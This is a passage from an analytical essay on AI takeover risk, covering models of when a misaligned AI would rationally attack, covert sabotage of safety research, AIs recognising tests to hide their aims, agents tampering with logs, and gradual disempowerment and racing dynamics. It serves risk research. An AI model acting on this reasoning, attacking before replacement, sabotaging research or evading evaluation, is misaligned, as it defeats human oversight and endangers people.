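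### Acting early on poor odds

In Bostrom's takeover story, the AI hides its intentions until it is strong enough to win. An AI with rivals may not be able to wait that long. Sotala's chapter uses a simple model by the researcher Carl Shulman to show when an attack is rational. Let $P$ be the AI's chance of success, and let $U_S$, $U_F$ and $U_C$ be the value it places on success, on failure and on continuing to cooperate. It attacks if

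$$PU_S+(1-P)U_F>U_C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P>\frac{U_C-U_F}{U_S-U_F}$$

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0 and cooperation 30. The AI will attack only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will take over, or that the developers will replace the AI, before it gains anything from cooperating. Cooperation is then worth only 6, so the AI will attack if its chance of success is above 6 percent, even though it is no more capable than before.

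The inequality shows whether to attack but not when. For example, suppose an AI's chance of success rises steadily from zero to 100 percent over two years of preparation. A rival may strike at any time, with the same risk every month, and does so after $m$ months on average. If the rival strikes first, the AI loses its chance. An AI that plans to act in month $t$ then succeeds with probability

$$S(t)=\frac{t}{24}\,e^{-t/m}$$

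The first factor rises with waiting, and the second falls because the rival is increasingly likely to have acted already. Another month of preparation is worthwhile as long as the proportional gain, $1/t$, is greater than the monthly risk, $1/m$. The best moment is therefore $t=m$, provided this is within the two years.

| Average time until the rival acts | Best time to act | Chance of success if the AI gets that far | Chance of success at the start |
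|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | month 18 | 75% | 28% |
| 12 months | month 12 | 50% | 18% |
| 6 months | month 6 | 25% | 9% |
| 2 months | month 2 | 8% | 3% |

More rivals make the AI act sooner. If three independent rivals each strike after six months on average, the first strike comes after two months on average, and the AI's best choice is to attack when its chance of success is 8 percent.

This calculation takes the rival's behaviour as given, but the rival faces the same problem. Game theorists have studied a version of it as a duel in which two equally skilled shooters walk towards each other with one bullet each. If each can hear the other fire, a shooter who misses can then be shot at point-blank range, so both should wait until their chance of hitting reaches 50 percent. If the guns are silent, each should fire at an unpredictable moment after that chance passes one in three. Rivalry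 between equals therefore need not lead them to attack with almost no chance of success. An attack at the very low odds in the table is more likely when the AI has a deadline that holding back would not change, such as the date on which its developer will replace it.

*A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes an AI that a company has just finished training and is still testing. The AI expects further training to produce a version of itself with different aims, and it expects competitors to finish their own models soon. It doesn't know whether it is the first of its kind. The post concludes that such an AI would probably do best to attempt a takeover, even with very little chance of success. It would have more reason to lie low if it expected later AIs to share some of its values, because a failed attempt might alarm people into solving the problem.

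Sotala imagines many AIs reasoning this way in a scenario called "the wars of the desperate AIs". Many developers build systems that are hostile but not very capable. Each system suspects that another may be stronger, so it turns on humanity despite the poor odds. Several cause catastrophic damage before people contain them.

Covert sabotage may suit a weak AI better than an open attack. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical misaligned AI in 2028 that knows it cannot overpower its developer. It mostly does its work, secretly sabotages some safety research and never attempts a takeover. Its more capable successor later succeeds. Sabotage is less risky, but it helps the first AI only if the successor will serve its aims. Redwood Research considers this doubtful, since two misaligned AIs will often want different things. Secretly training the successor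 to share its aims would also be hard, given that the developer, working openly, failed to train the first AI to share the developer's own.

Redwood Research therefore proposes offering such an AI a deal. The AI would reveal its misalignment and stop its sabotage, and in return the developer would give money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In Shulman's model, a deal raises the value of cooperation to the AI. An offer worth 20 to the AI in the example would raise the minimum chance of success at which it attacks from 6 to 20 percent. But the AI has to believe the offer, and it cannot enforce a contract in court.

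An AI might also attack because it overestimates its chances. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023) argues that before any AI can conquer the world, one will wrongly believe that it can. AI systems should do best at tasks where they get feedback, such as influencing public opinion, and they cannot practise winning a world war in the same way. One reader replied on LessWrong that training weeds out overconfident systems, for example because they lose money on the stock market. Such training should make AIs better at judging investments, but it may not much improve their judgement of takeovers, which they have never tried.

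The argument for an early attack needs the motive premise, and it needs people to miss the danger until the attack begins. It does not need the lead premise, because the pressure to attack comes from the lack of a secure lead. Faster progress adds to this pressure because rivals and successors arrive sooner, but even in a gradual takeoff an AI could face the choice of whether to attack early.

### Whether many AIs would act as one

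In the scenarios so far, each AI acts alone. If many AIs acted together, they might be able to take over even though none of them was ahead. The main reason to doubt that they would act together is Grace's point that different people control different copies of an AI. A company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations and adapt each to the buyer's goals, so the copies would often work against one another.

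This is a good objection if the copies do what their owners want, but the takeover argument assumes that they don't. An owner decides what instructions a copy receives. If training has given the model a hidden aim, though, every copy may have that aim, whoever is paying for it. This is why Sotala counts all copies with the same goals as a single AI. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI agents coordinated outside their assigned task. The incident shows that copies can begin to cooperate without being told to, but not that they share any long-term aim.

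Copies of one model could still fail to act together. Their goals may change with the prompt, so that a model schemes in one setting and behaves well in another. Copies may also have selfish goals. If each wants to keep itself running, they compete for the same chips. Even copies that agree have to find each other and plan without their operators noticing.

AI systems from different developers have less in common, but they may gain from cooperating. Sotala's chapter summarises an argument by the writer J. Storrs Hall that AIs will prefer to trade with one another because they can exchange ideas much faster than people can. Hall imagined an AI economy growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in ten years, doubling about every seven months. Such a community could become more powerful than humanity even if no member could do so alone.

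But trade does not require a common plan. Companies that buy from each other still compete, and they rarely join forces to overthrow a government. AIs planning a joint takeover would have to agree on how to divide the gains and trust each other to keep the agreement. Any of them might do better by warning people in exchange for a reward. Redwood Research notes that people have an advantage in bargaining with an early AI because they can negotiate openly with it before its more powerful successors exist.

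People could try to use this rivalry by having AIs monitor each other. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed this in 2007, according to a reader of Grace's summary of Bostrom's fifth chapter. Since people may be too slow to monitor advanced AIs, Omohundro wanted the AIs to do it under a kind of constitution, with each having an interest in stopping any that broke the rules. The proposal depends on the unity premise being false, because monitors that shared a common aim with the offenders would help them.

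The argument for a joint takeover therefore needs the unity premise along with the conversion, motive and correction premises. It does not need any project to be ahead, because the outcome depends on the combined strength of the AIs compared with that of people. It also does not need a fast takeoff, since AIs could take decades to become strong enough.

### Losing control without a takeover

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways people could lose control gradually. In the first, AI makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure. A company can measure its profits and a police force can count reported crimes, but it is much harder to measure whether people live well or are safe. AI might reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them. As institutions rely more on such systems, they get better at improving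 the figures but worse at achieving what the figures are meant to measure. People can see that something is wrong but gradually lose the ability to correct it.

In Christiano's second story, developers train AI systems by selecting those that perform well, and a system that seeks influence may perform well because good behaviour is a way to gain it. Such systems might cooperate for years while people can still replace them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes some automated systems fail. If people can no longer run society without AI, the influence-seeking systems have less reason to cooperate. Many may stop at about the same time, even without a shared plan, because the same change in circumstances affects them all.

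The first story needs neither the unity premise nor an AI that seeks power. The second needs the motive premise, but its many systems react alike instead of acting as one agent. In both, by the time people see the problem, society depends on AI too heavily for them to correct it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. It begins with why economies and governments serve people at all. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on human work. When the paper appeared, consumer spending made up about 70 percent of American output, and labour's share of output had been around 60 percent for more than a century. Companies supply coffee because consumers have money to spend, and consumers have money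 mainly because somebody needs their work.

If AI does the work, this dependence disappears. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. People have less reason to spend years learning skills that AI may soon replace, and without those skills they are easier to replace. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Voters could try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

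Companies may make this change even when they know it is risky. Sotala's chapter gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. Other firms still let software trade for them because the profits are large. Sotala also notes that officials may follow an AI's advice without question because they won't be blamed if the advice is wrong.

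Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder case, people stay rich through investments or government payments but lose influence over the economy's direction. In the worse case, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford basic necessities. The worse case is clearly a catastrophe. In the milder case, people's standard of living may not fall, so whether it is a catastrophe depends partly on how much they value controlling their own future.

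Other writers expect the gradual decline to end in a sudden collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. No single AI causes it, so shutting down one dangerous system would not prevent it.

One objection to these scenarios is that people will still own the machines. If AIs faithfully serve their owners, the owners can ask them how to avoid losing control. This is a strong reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose its influence. It is less reassuring for the many people who own hardly any shares, because they might end up ruled by a few owners.

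Even the owners could come under pressure to step aside. Suppose AI runs half of all companies on its own and people run the other half. If the AI-run companies grow by 20 percent a year and the others by 15 percent, the AI-run share rises to 70 percent after twenty years and 89 percent after fifty, which leaves time for many elections. At growth rates of 100 and 50 percent, the share reaches 89 percent in a little over seven years. Gradual disempowerment does not need the speed premise, but fast growth makes it much harder to reverse.

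*Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that these scenarios leave out conflict. Jedlička reads Kulveit and colleagues as describing only feedback loops that make the danger worse, with society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have formed movements, changed laws and resisted new technologies, and their reactions have depended on how they understood events. He expects such reactions to slow, redirect or reverse the spread of AI.

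Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is only one of many possible futures, and he gives good reasons to expect opposition, but he does not show that it would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they argue that economic, political and cultural pressures would undermine it. The outcome depends mainly on whether people organise while governments and companies still need them, because strikes and tax revolts are much less effective once that need is gone.

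The correction premise is the most important one for gradual disempowerment. The lead and unity premises are unnecessary. The conversion premise holds in an unusual way, because people hand over power voluntarily as AI becomes more useful. The motive premise holds only loosely, since each AI may do exactly what its company or government asks while those institutions pursue profit or power in ways that no longer benefit people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

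### War over an expected advantage

Expectations about AI could cause a catastrophe before AI does. Jedlička compares them to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe a sound bank is about to fail, and their withdrawals make it fail. Similarly, a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack to prevent it, even if the rival's project would never have produced one.

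Let $q$ be the probability that the government assigns to its rival gaining a decisive advantage, $s$ the chance that an attack would prevent this, $L$ the loss from coming under the rival's domination and $W$ the expected cost of attacking. An attack seems worthwhile if

$$qsL>W, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{W}{sL}$$

For example, suppose an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project and a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would be as bad as domination. If attacking has no other downsides, it seems worthwhile once $q$ is above 20 percent. The true probability does not affect this calculation and could be zero.

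Governments have acted on such fears before. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from getting a bomb, and Iraq then expanded its nuclear programme in secret. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

A war of this kind can start even if all six premises are false, as long as leaders believe the speed, lead and conversion premises about a rival's project and expect the rival to use its advantage against them. They don't need to think the rival is hostile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes developers who rush to deploy their own AI because they think a competitor's safety measures are worse. The same worry could persuade a government to sabotage the competitor.

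*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using this fear to keep the peace. Under its plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The paper argues that something like this will happen anyway, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to disrupt. It recommends that governments make this deterrence safer by agreeing on which projects are acceptable, allowing inspections and building data centres far from cities.

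According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this kind of deterrence requires clear limits on AI development, a way to detect violations, and states that are able and willing to carry out their threats. Each project's security must also be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for other states to observe and sabotage the project. In 2026, a well-resourced state could get past AI companies' defences, but terrorists and criminals probably could too.

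Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that governments would believe the threats. Every state would have to be confident that its rivals took superintelligence seriously and would risk war to stop it. North Korea correctly bet that nobody would risk war to stop it from building nuclear weapons, and a nuclear test is much easier to recognise than an AI project approaching superintelligence. Mowshowitz also expects bombing data centres to lead to full-scale war. Milder sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, and he is unsure what that would achieve.

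A delay of a few months could matter more than this suggests, because the American lead over China in AI models is also measured in months. Sabotage might therefore remove that lead and make the lead premise false, even if it could not keep superintelligence from arriving eventually. It would not reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment, and it would leave more rival AIs with reason to act early.

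*Against racing to AGI* argues for deterrence over a race because deterrence slows both sides. But it warns that AI may help projects detect spies and block cyberattacks. If missile strikes became the only form of sabotage that still worked, states could deter each other only by threatening to launch them, and any false alarm about a rival's progress could start a war.

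## How speed and rivalry affect the time to notice and correct mistakes

The correction premise is that humans will not notice and fix the problem in time. A slower takeoff should weaken this premise, because people would have longer to do both. The premise concerns missed warnings about one's own AI, which could let a takeover succeed. A false alarm about a rival's AI is a separate risk because it could start a war.

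Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares doubt that the extra time would save anyone. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. In a supplement on the book's website, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they call a very fast takeoff fairly likely but say their conclusion doesn't depend on it. They assume only that AI will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people.

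### The first AI that could win

If an AI weaker than humanity attempts a takeover, it fails and people can study what went wrong, but a stronger AI succeeds. Any method of giving AI safe aims therefore has to work on the first AI that could win. Nobody can test this in advance, because a test in which the AI could really take over would already be the real situation. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* pairs this claim with another from Yudkowsky's "list of lethalities": safe behaviour that developers train into a harmless AI has to persist when the AI is in conditions where it is dangerous. If it doesn't persist, the outcome is the same whether takeoff lasts ten weeks or ten years.

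Yudkowsky and Soares treat speed mainly as a reason to act soon. Small changes can have huge effects near a threshold. A chain reaction in uranium dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, and runs away if it leads to slightly more. The human brain, Yudkowsky's main evidence in his debate with Hanson, is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar threshold ahead of it. If it does, needing to grow by a factor of three or four is not much of a barrier, since by an unofficial estimate OpenAI's largest models grew about a thousandfold in four years.

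In reply to *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky's institute, one reader thought a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work on AI of nearly human ability. That is only a personal judgement, but the three years would make no difference only if everything people learned and built in that time were useless.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), ties the idea of a critical try to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. He separates four cases: one AI could take over alone, several could coordinate to take over, or many could disempower people without coordinating, either by all seeking power within a short period or by doing so over a long one. The demand to get everything right at once fits the single-AI case best. When many systems seek power over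 a long period, some may fail visibly while people can still deal with the others.

The strength an AI needs to take over also changes over time. In a gradual takeoff, it would face slightly older AI systems, better-protected computers and officials who had handled earlier incidents, so an AI strong enough to take over in 2026 might fail in 2030. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can rehearse a confrontation with an AI capable of taking over, but a gradual takeoff still helps if defences improve faster than AI's ability to overcome them, or if lessons from weak systems still apply to strong ones.

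### Which lessons carry over

Some lessons from today's agents will clearly still apply to more capable ones. Chan and colleagues report that in the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. Developers could learn from this that their barriers were weak, that agents may cooperate without being told to, and that a log is poor evidence if the agent can edit it.

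Lessons about an AI's aims are less reliable. A weak AI may behave well because it has good aims, or because it has bad ones and no chance of success. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is hiding bad aims, and $c$ the chance that one test would expose such a model. If the model passes $n$ independent tests, the new probability $p'$ follows from

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-c)^n$$

For example, let $p$ be 20 percent and $c$ 2 percent. After 100 passed tests, the probability of hidden aims is about 3 percent. But if a model with hidden aims would recognise 90 of the tests and behave well in them, only the other ten provide evidence, and the probability is still about 17 percent. If it would recognise every test, the probability stays at 20 percent no matter how many the developers run.

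AI systems already recognise some tests. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that these systems adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Fixing a fault can also create false confidence. If developers catch an AI scheming and retrain it until it seems to stop, they cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether they have removed the aim behind the scheming or only taught the AI to avoid whatever gave it away.

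In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published by Patel (2026), one of the main disagreements between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil was how much the good behaviour of today's AI should reassure anyone. That behaviour shows what current training usually produces, but it is much weaker evidence of how an AI would act if it had a real opportunity to seize power, since no AI has yet had one.

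A failed takeover attempt would be the clearest warning. AI systems that expect rivals or replacement have a reason to act early, so competition between them could bring such a warning sooner. But the warning would come only from systems with a reason to hurry, and an AI that could safely wait would stay hidden.

People may also get worse at learning from failures. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over AI research, people could lose the opportunity and expertise to find faults. They also say that recent generations of models have already become harder to oversee. A misaligned AI doing AI research could corrupt the training of its successors.

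### How long a correction takes

The OpenAI incident gives some idea of how quickly people respond now. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. Their online activity grew in June, and in July they began hacking other companies. OpenAI disclosed the incident at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it was much worse than the first announcements had suggested. The public therefore got its first account two to three months after the agents got loose, and a fuller one about a month later.

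If a correction takes $D$ months and AI is improving at $V$ times the old pace, AI will make as much progress in that time as it would have made in $VD$ months at the old pace. The table compares a three-month response with a law that takes two years.

| Pace of AI progress | Progress during a three-month response | Progress while a law takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 2 years |
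| 2 times | 6 months | 4 years |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| 100 times | 25 years | 200 years |

If AI development moves at twice its old pace, as METR estimates it does at Anthropic, the systems in use after a three-month response are still much like those that failed. At a hundred times the old pace, the systems that failed would be long obsolete by then. AI could shorten parts of the response, for example by reading millions of transcripts, but it can do less to shorten the time that boards, courts and parliaments need to decide.

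The deadline for a correction may also pass without anyone noticing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes a visible takeover from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the result. The point of no return may come before the visible takeover, so people who wait for unmistakable evidence could respond promptly and still be too late.

### Threats that outrun their remedies

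Even if AI speeds up protective work, it may speed up threats more. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

Design is already a small part of the time it takes to get a new vaccine authorised. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than a week.

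In a hypothetical case, designing a new threat takes 12 months, and designing a remedy takes another 12 months once the threat appears. A physical remedy needs a further 12 months for trials and production, while a digital one needs none. AI then makes all design work ten times as fast.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time between new threats | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| Time to a physical remedy | 24 months | 13.2 months |
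| Physical threats without a remedy at any time | 2 | 11 |
| Time to a digital remedy | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| Digital threats without a remedy at any time | 1 | 1 |

The physical remedy arrives sooner than before, but new threats appear so much faster that the number left unanswered rises more than fivefold. In the digital case, defence keeps pace with attack, which is why Chan and colleagues think cybersecurity may cope better than biology.

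Real digital defences are slower than in this example, because somebody has to install them. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry malware used that flaw to disable computers around the world whose owners had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals.

The order in which AI abilities arrive also matters. A model that can help design a pathogen might come before adequate safeguards against misuse. But AI might also become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does in general, which would give society more time. Chan and colleagues add that AI could speed up safety research, and that experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow dangerous technologies. Physical delays help if an attacker needs to build a factory, but they hurt if only the defender needs one.

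### A race in which precautions cost time

Gradual progress helps people notice and correct mistakes only if developers are willing to use the extra time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to work out when developers would be willing to do so.

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

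Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. If the enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the result depends on the leader's margin over the second team, $\Delta$. Suppose the leader chooses safety $s$. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is $s(1-e)$. Overtaking is worthwhile if

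$$s-\Delta>s(1-e), \qquad\text{or}\qquad s>\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if $\Delta$ is at least as large as $e$. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, its safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

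A team that knows only its own capability $x$ chooses $s=x/(en-e+1)$, so weak teams take the greatest risks. If teams don't even know their own capabilities, they all choose $s=\mu/(en)$. In both cases safety cannot exceed 1. The table applies these formulas with $\mu=2$.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
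| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk always rises with enmity and always falls as $\mu$ increases. A higher $\mu$ means that skill matters more in deciding the race, so competitors gain less by cutting precautions. If $\mu$ is close to 0, the only equilibrium has no precautions.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With $\mu=5$ and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

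The most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Yet making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, $\mu=1$ and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42 percent in the public case and 56 percent in the private one. The public case is closest to the situation of AI companies in 2026, which publish benchmark scores for every major release, although they conceal their unreleased models.

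These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one round, in which the first AI determines the outcome and nobody learns from failures, so it assumes much of the takeover argument. It also treats all teams as equally hostile and equally well informed about the danger, but a team that underestimates the risk would take fewer precautions than the formulas imply. Finally, it assumes that a team can always achieve complete safety by accepting a competitive disadvantage, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone knows how to achieve it. None of these assumptions is needed for the model's main lesson that caution is more likely to lose a developer its lead when a rival is close behind than when it is far ahead.

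### Spending a lead on safety

A large lead makes domination easier, but it also lets the leader slow down. A developer six months ahead can spend those months on testing or on extending its advantage, and if it spends them all on testing, its rivals will have caught up by the end. Outsiders have to trust the developer with that choice and may not be able to see what it chose.

An accelerating takeoff leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. In the earlier example of a three-year takeoff in which most research is public, a one-year lead shrinks to about five months when progress is ten times as fast. If AI speeds up safety research by the same factor, the leader can still do more than four years' worth of it in those five months. If safety research depends on slow human judgement, the leader can do only five months' worth, and the systems it has to check are far more capable.

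Theft by a rival could reduce the lead to almost nothing. In the model, $\Delta$ would then be close to 0, and the leader could take hardly any precautions without falling behind. Better security would let the leader be more careful, but it would also protect the advantage that makes domination possible.

A developer can still take some precautions without waiting for its rivals. In late 2026 Dario Amodei published the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, it sets out what AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic had already taken alone. But the model implies that a company can take only limited precautions alone while a hostile rival is close behind, so laws or agreements that bind all developers matter.

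### Whether racing defeats itself

Supporters of a race, including Aschenbrenner, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the first state to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, that China will try to build it, and that the United States therefore has to build it first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

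In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the same assumptions for the sake of argument, namely that superintelligence would bring such an advantage and that states are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. They reply that, if so, a race exposes the United States to three dangers.

China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep its project secret, but the data centres and power supplies would be hard to hide. China might also hold back if it thought it could win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. China might keep up by stealing American secrets, and it would have more reason to attack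 if it failed to get them.

Second, a project that succeeded might lose control of its AI. An AI that could defeat a great power's army could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman think a military advantage that large probably requires extremely rapid progress, because rivals could notice a gradual lead and either copy it or interfere. Rapid progress also leaves the least time to develop ways to control the AI. Third, the few people who controlled the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

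In their example of why racing appeals to states, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about its survival will go ahead. But if inspections could reduce the 20 percent to 5 percent, the same state would prefer to hold back.

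Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability $p$ does better by holding back if

$$10p>2p+(1-p), \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{1}{9}$$

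On these numbers, a state does better to cooperate if the probability $p$ that the other side will cooperate is just over 11 percent. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, $p$ would have to exceed 50 percent. If it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did, which is the classic prisoner's dilemma. The argument for cooperation therefore depends on whether governments believe that a race would probably turn out badly even for the winner.

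This argument is a strong answer to anyone who wants a race because superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful. It gives little reason not to pursue a general lead in technology, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. It also applies less directly to companies, which would compete for customers and investors even with no hope of military dominance. An agreement would need inspections, through which each side would learn how close the other is to superintelligence. If the agreement collapsed, that knowledge could make the resumed race more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

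### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, no longer expects it to leave enough time. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He explained his reasons that November in three lectures in Toronto and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he spoke as a private citizen.

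Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and that even an American president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the forecast from the first lecture that a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano hoped the true risk was lower because governments might intervene. He thought much of the risk was more than a year away but saw "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months."

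In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano called the chance of a takeover in the coming year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk." He thought it would be significantly more than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed, without precautions that slowed them down significantly. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. Together, the two full-speed figures imply that if superintelligence arrived in that year, the chance of a takeover within the same year would be well above 30 percent.

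Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is automating its own development, according to quotations in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Automation could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour, and he thinks developers would quite likely lose control during a rapid intelligence explosion. He cited METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had accelerated, and hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

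Häggström (2026) summarises his scenario in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. A swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the American government. In one of the Toronto lectures, Christiano said that an AI could also recruit human allies and exploit quarrels between governments, companies and the public. If a government tried to shut the AI down, people might not know whether the AI was dangerous or the government was abusing its power.

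Christiano thinks developers should slow down without waiting for clearer evidence. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. "Extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the algorithmic work. Fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. Without the fix, if a company stopped for safety reasons, an adversary could continue with its stolen methods. Christiano admits that few people share his view, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on one.

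Other forecasters give different odds. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Mowshowitz thinks AI will probably not take over AI research completely in 2027, though he gives it a substantial chance. He warns that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the default. The evidence Christiano cites comes largely from tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved most. His 10 percent is an informed judgement and could easily be several times too high or too low.

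As Christiano predicted in 2018, weaker systems have shown the world what AI can do before the most powerful ones arrive. He said the past three to six months had brought roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something really bad. But he now thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which would be a fast takeoff. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said, and he wants developers to slow down now so they can slow down later.
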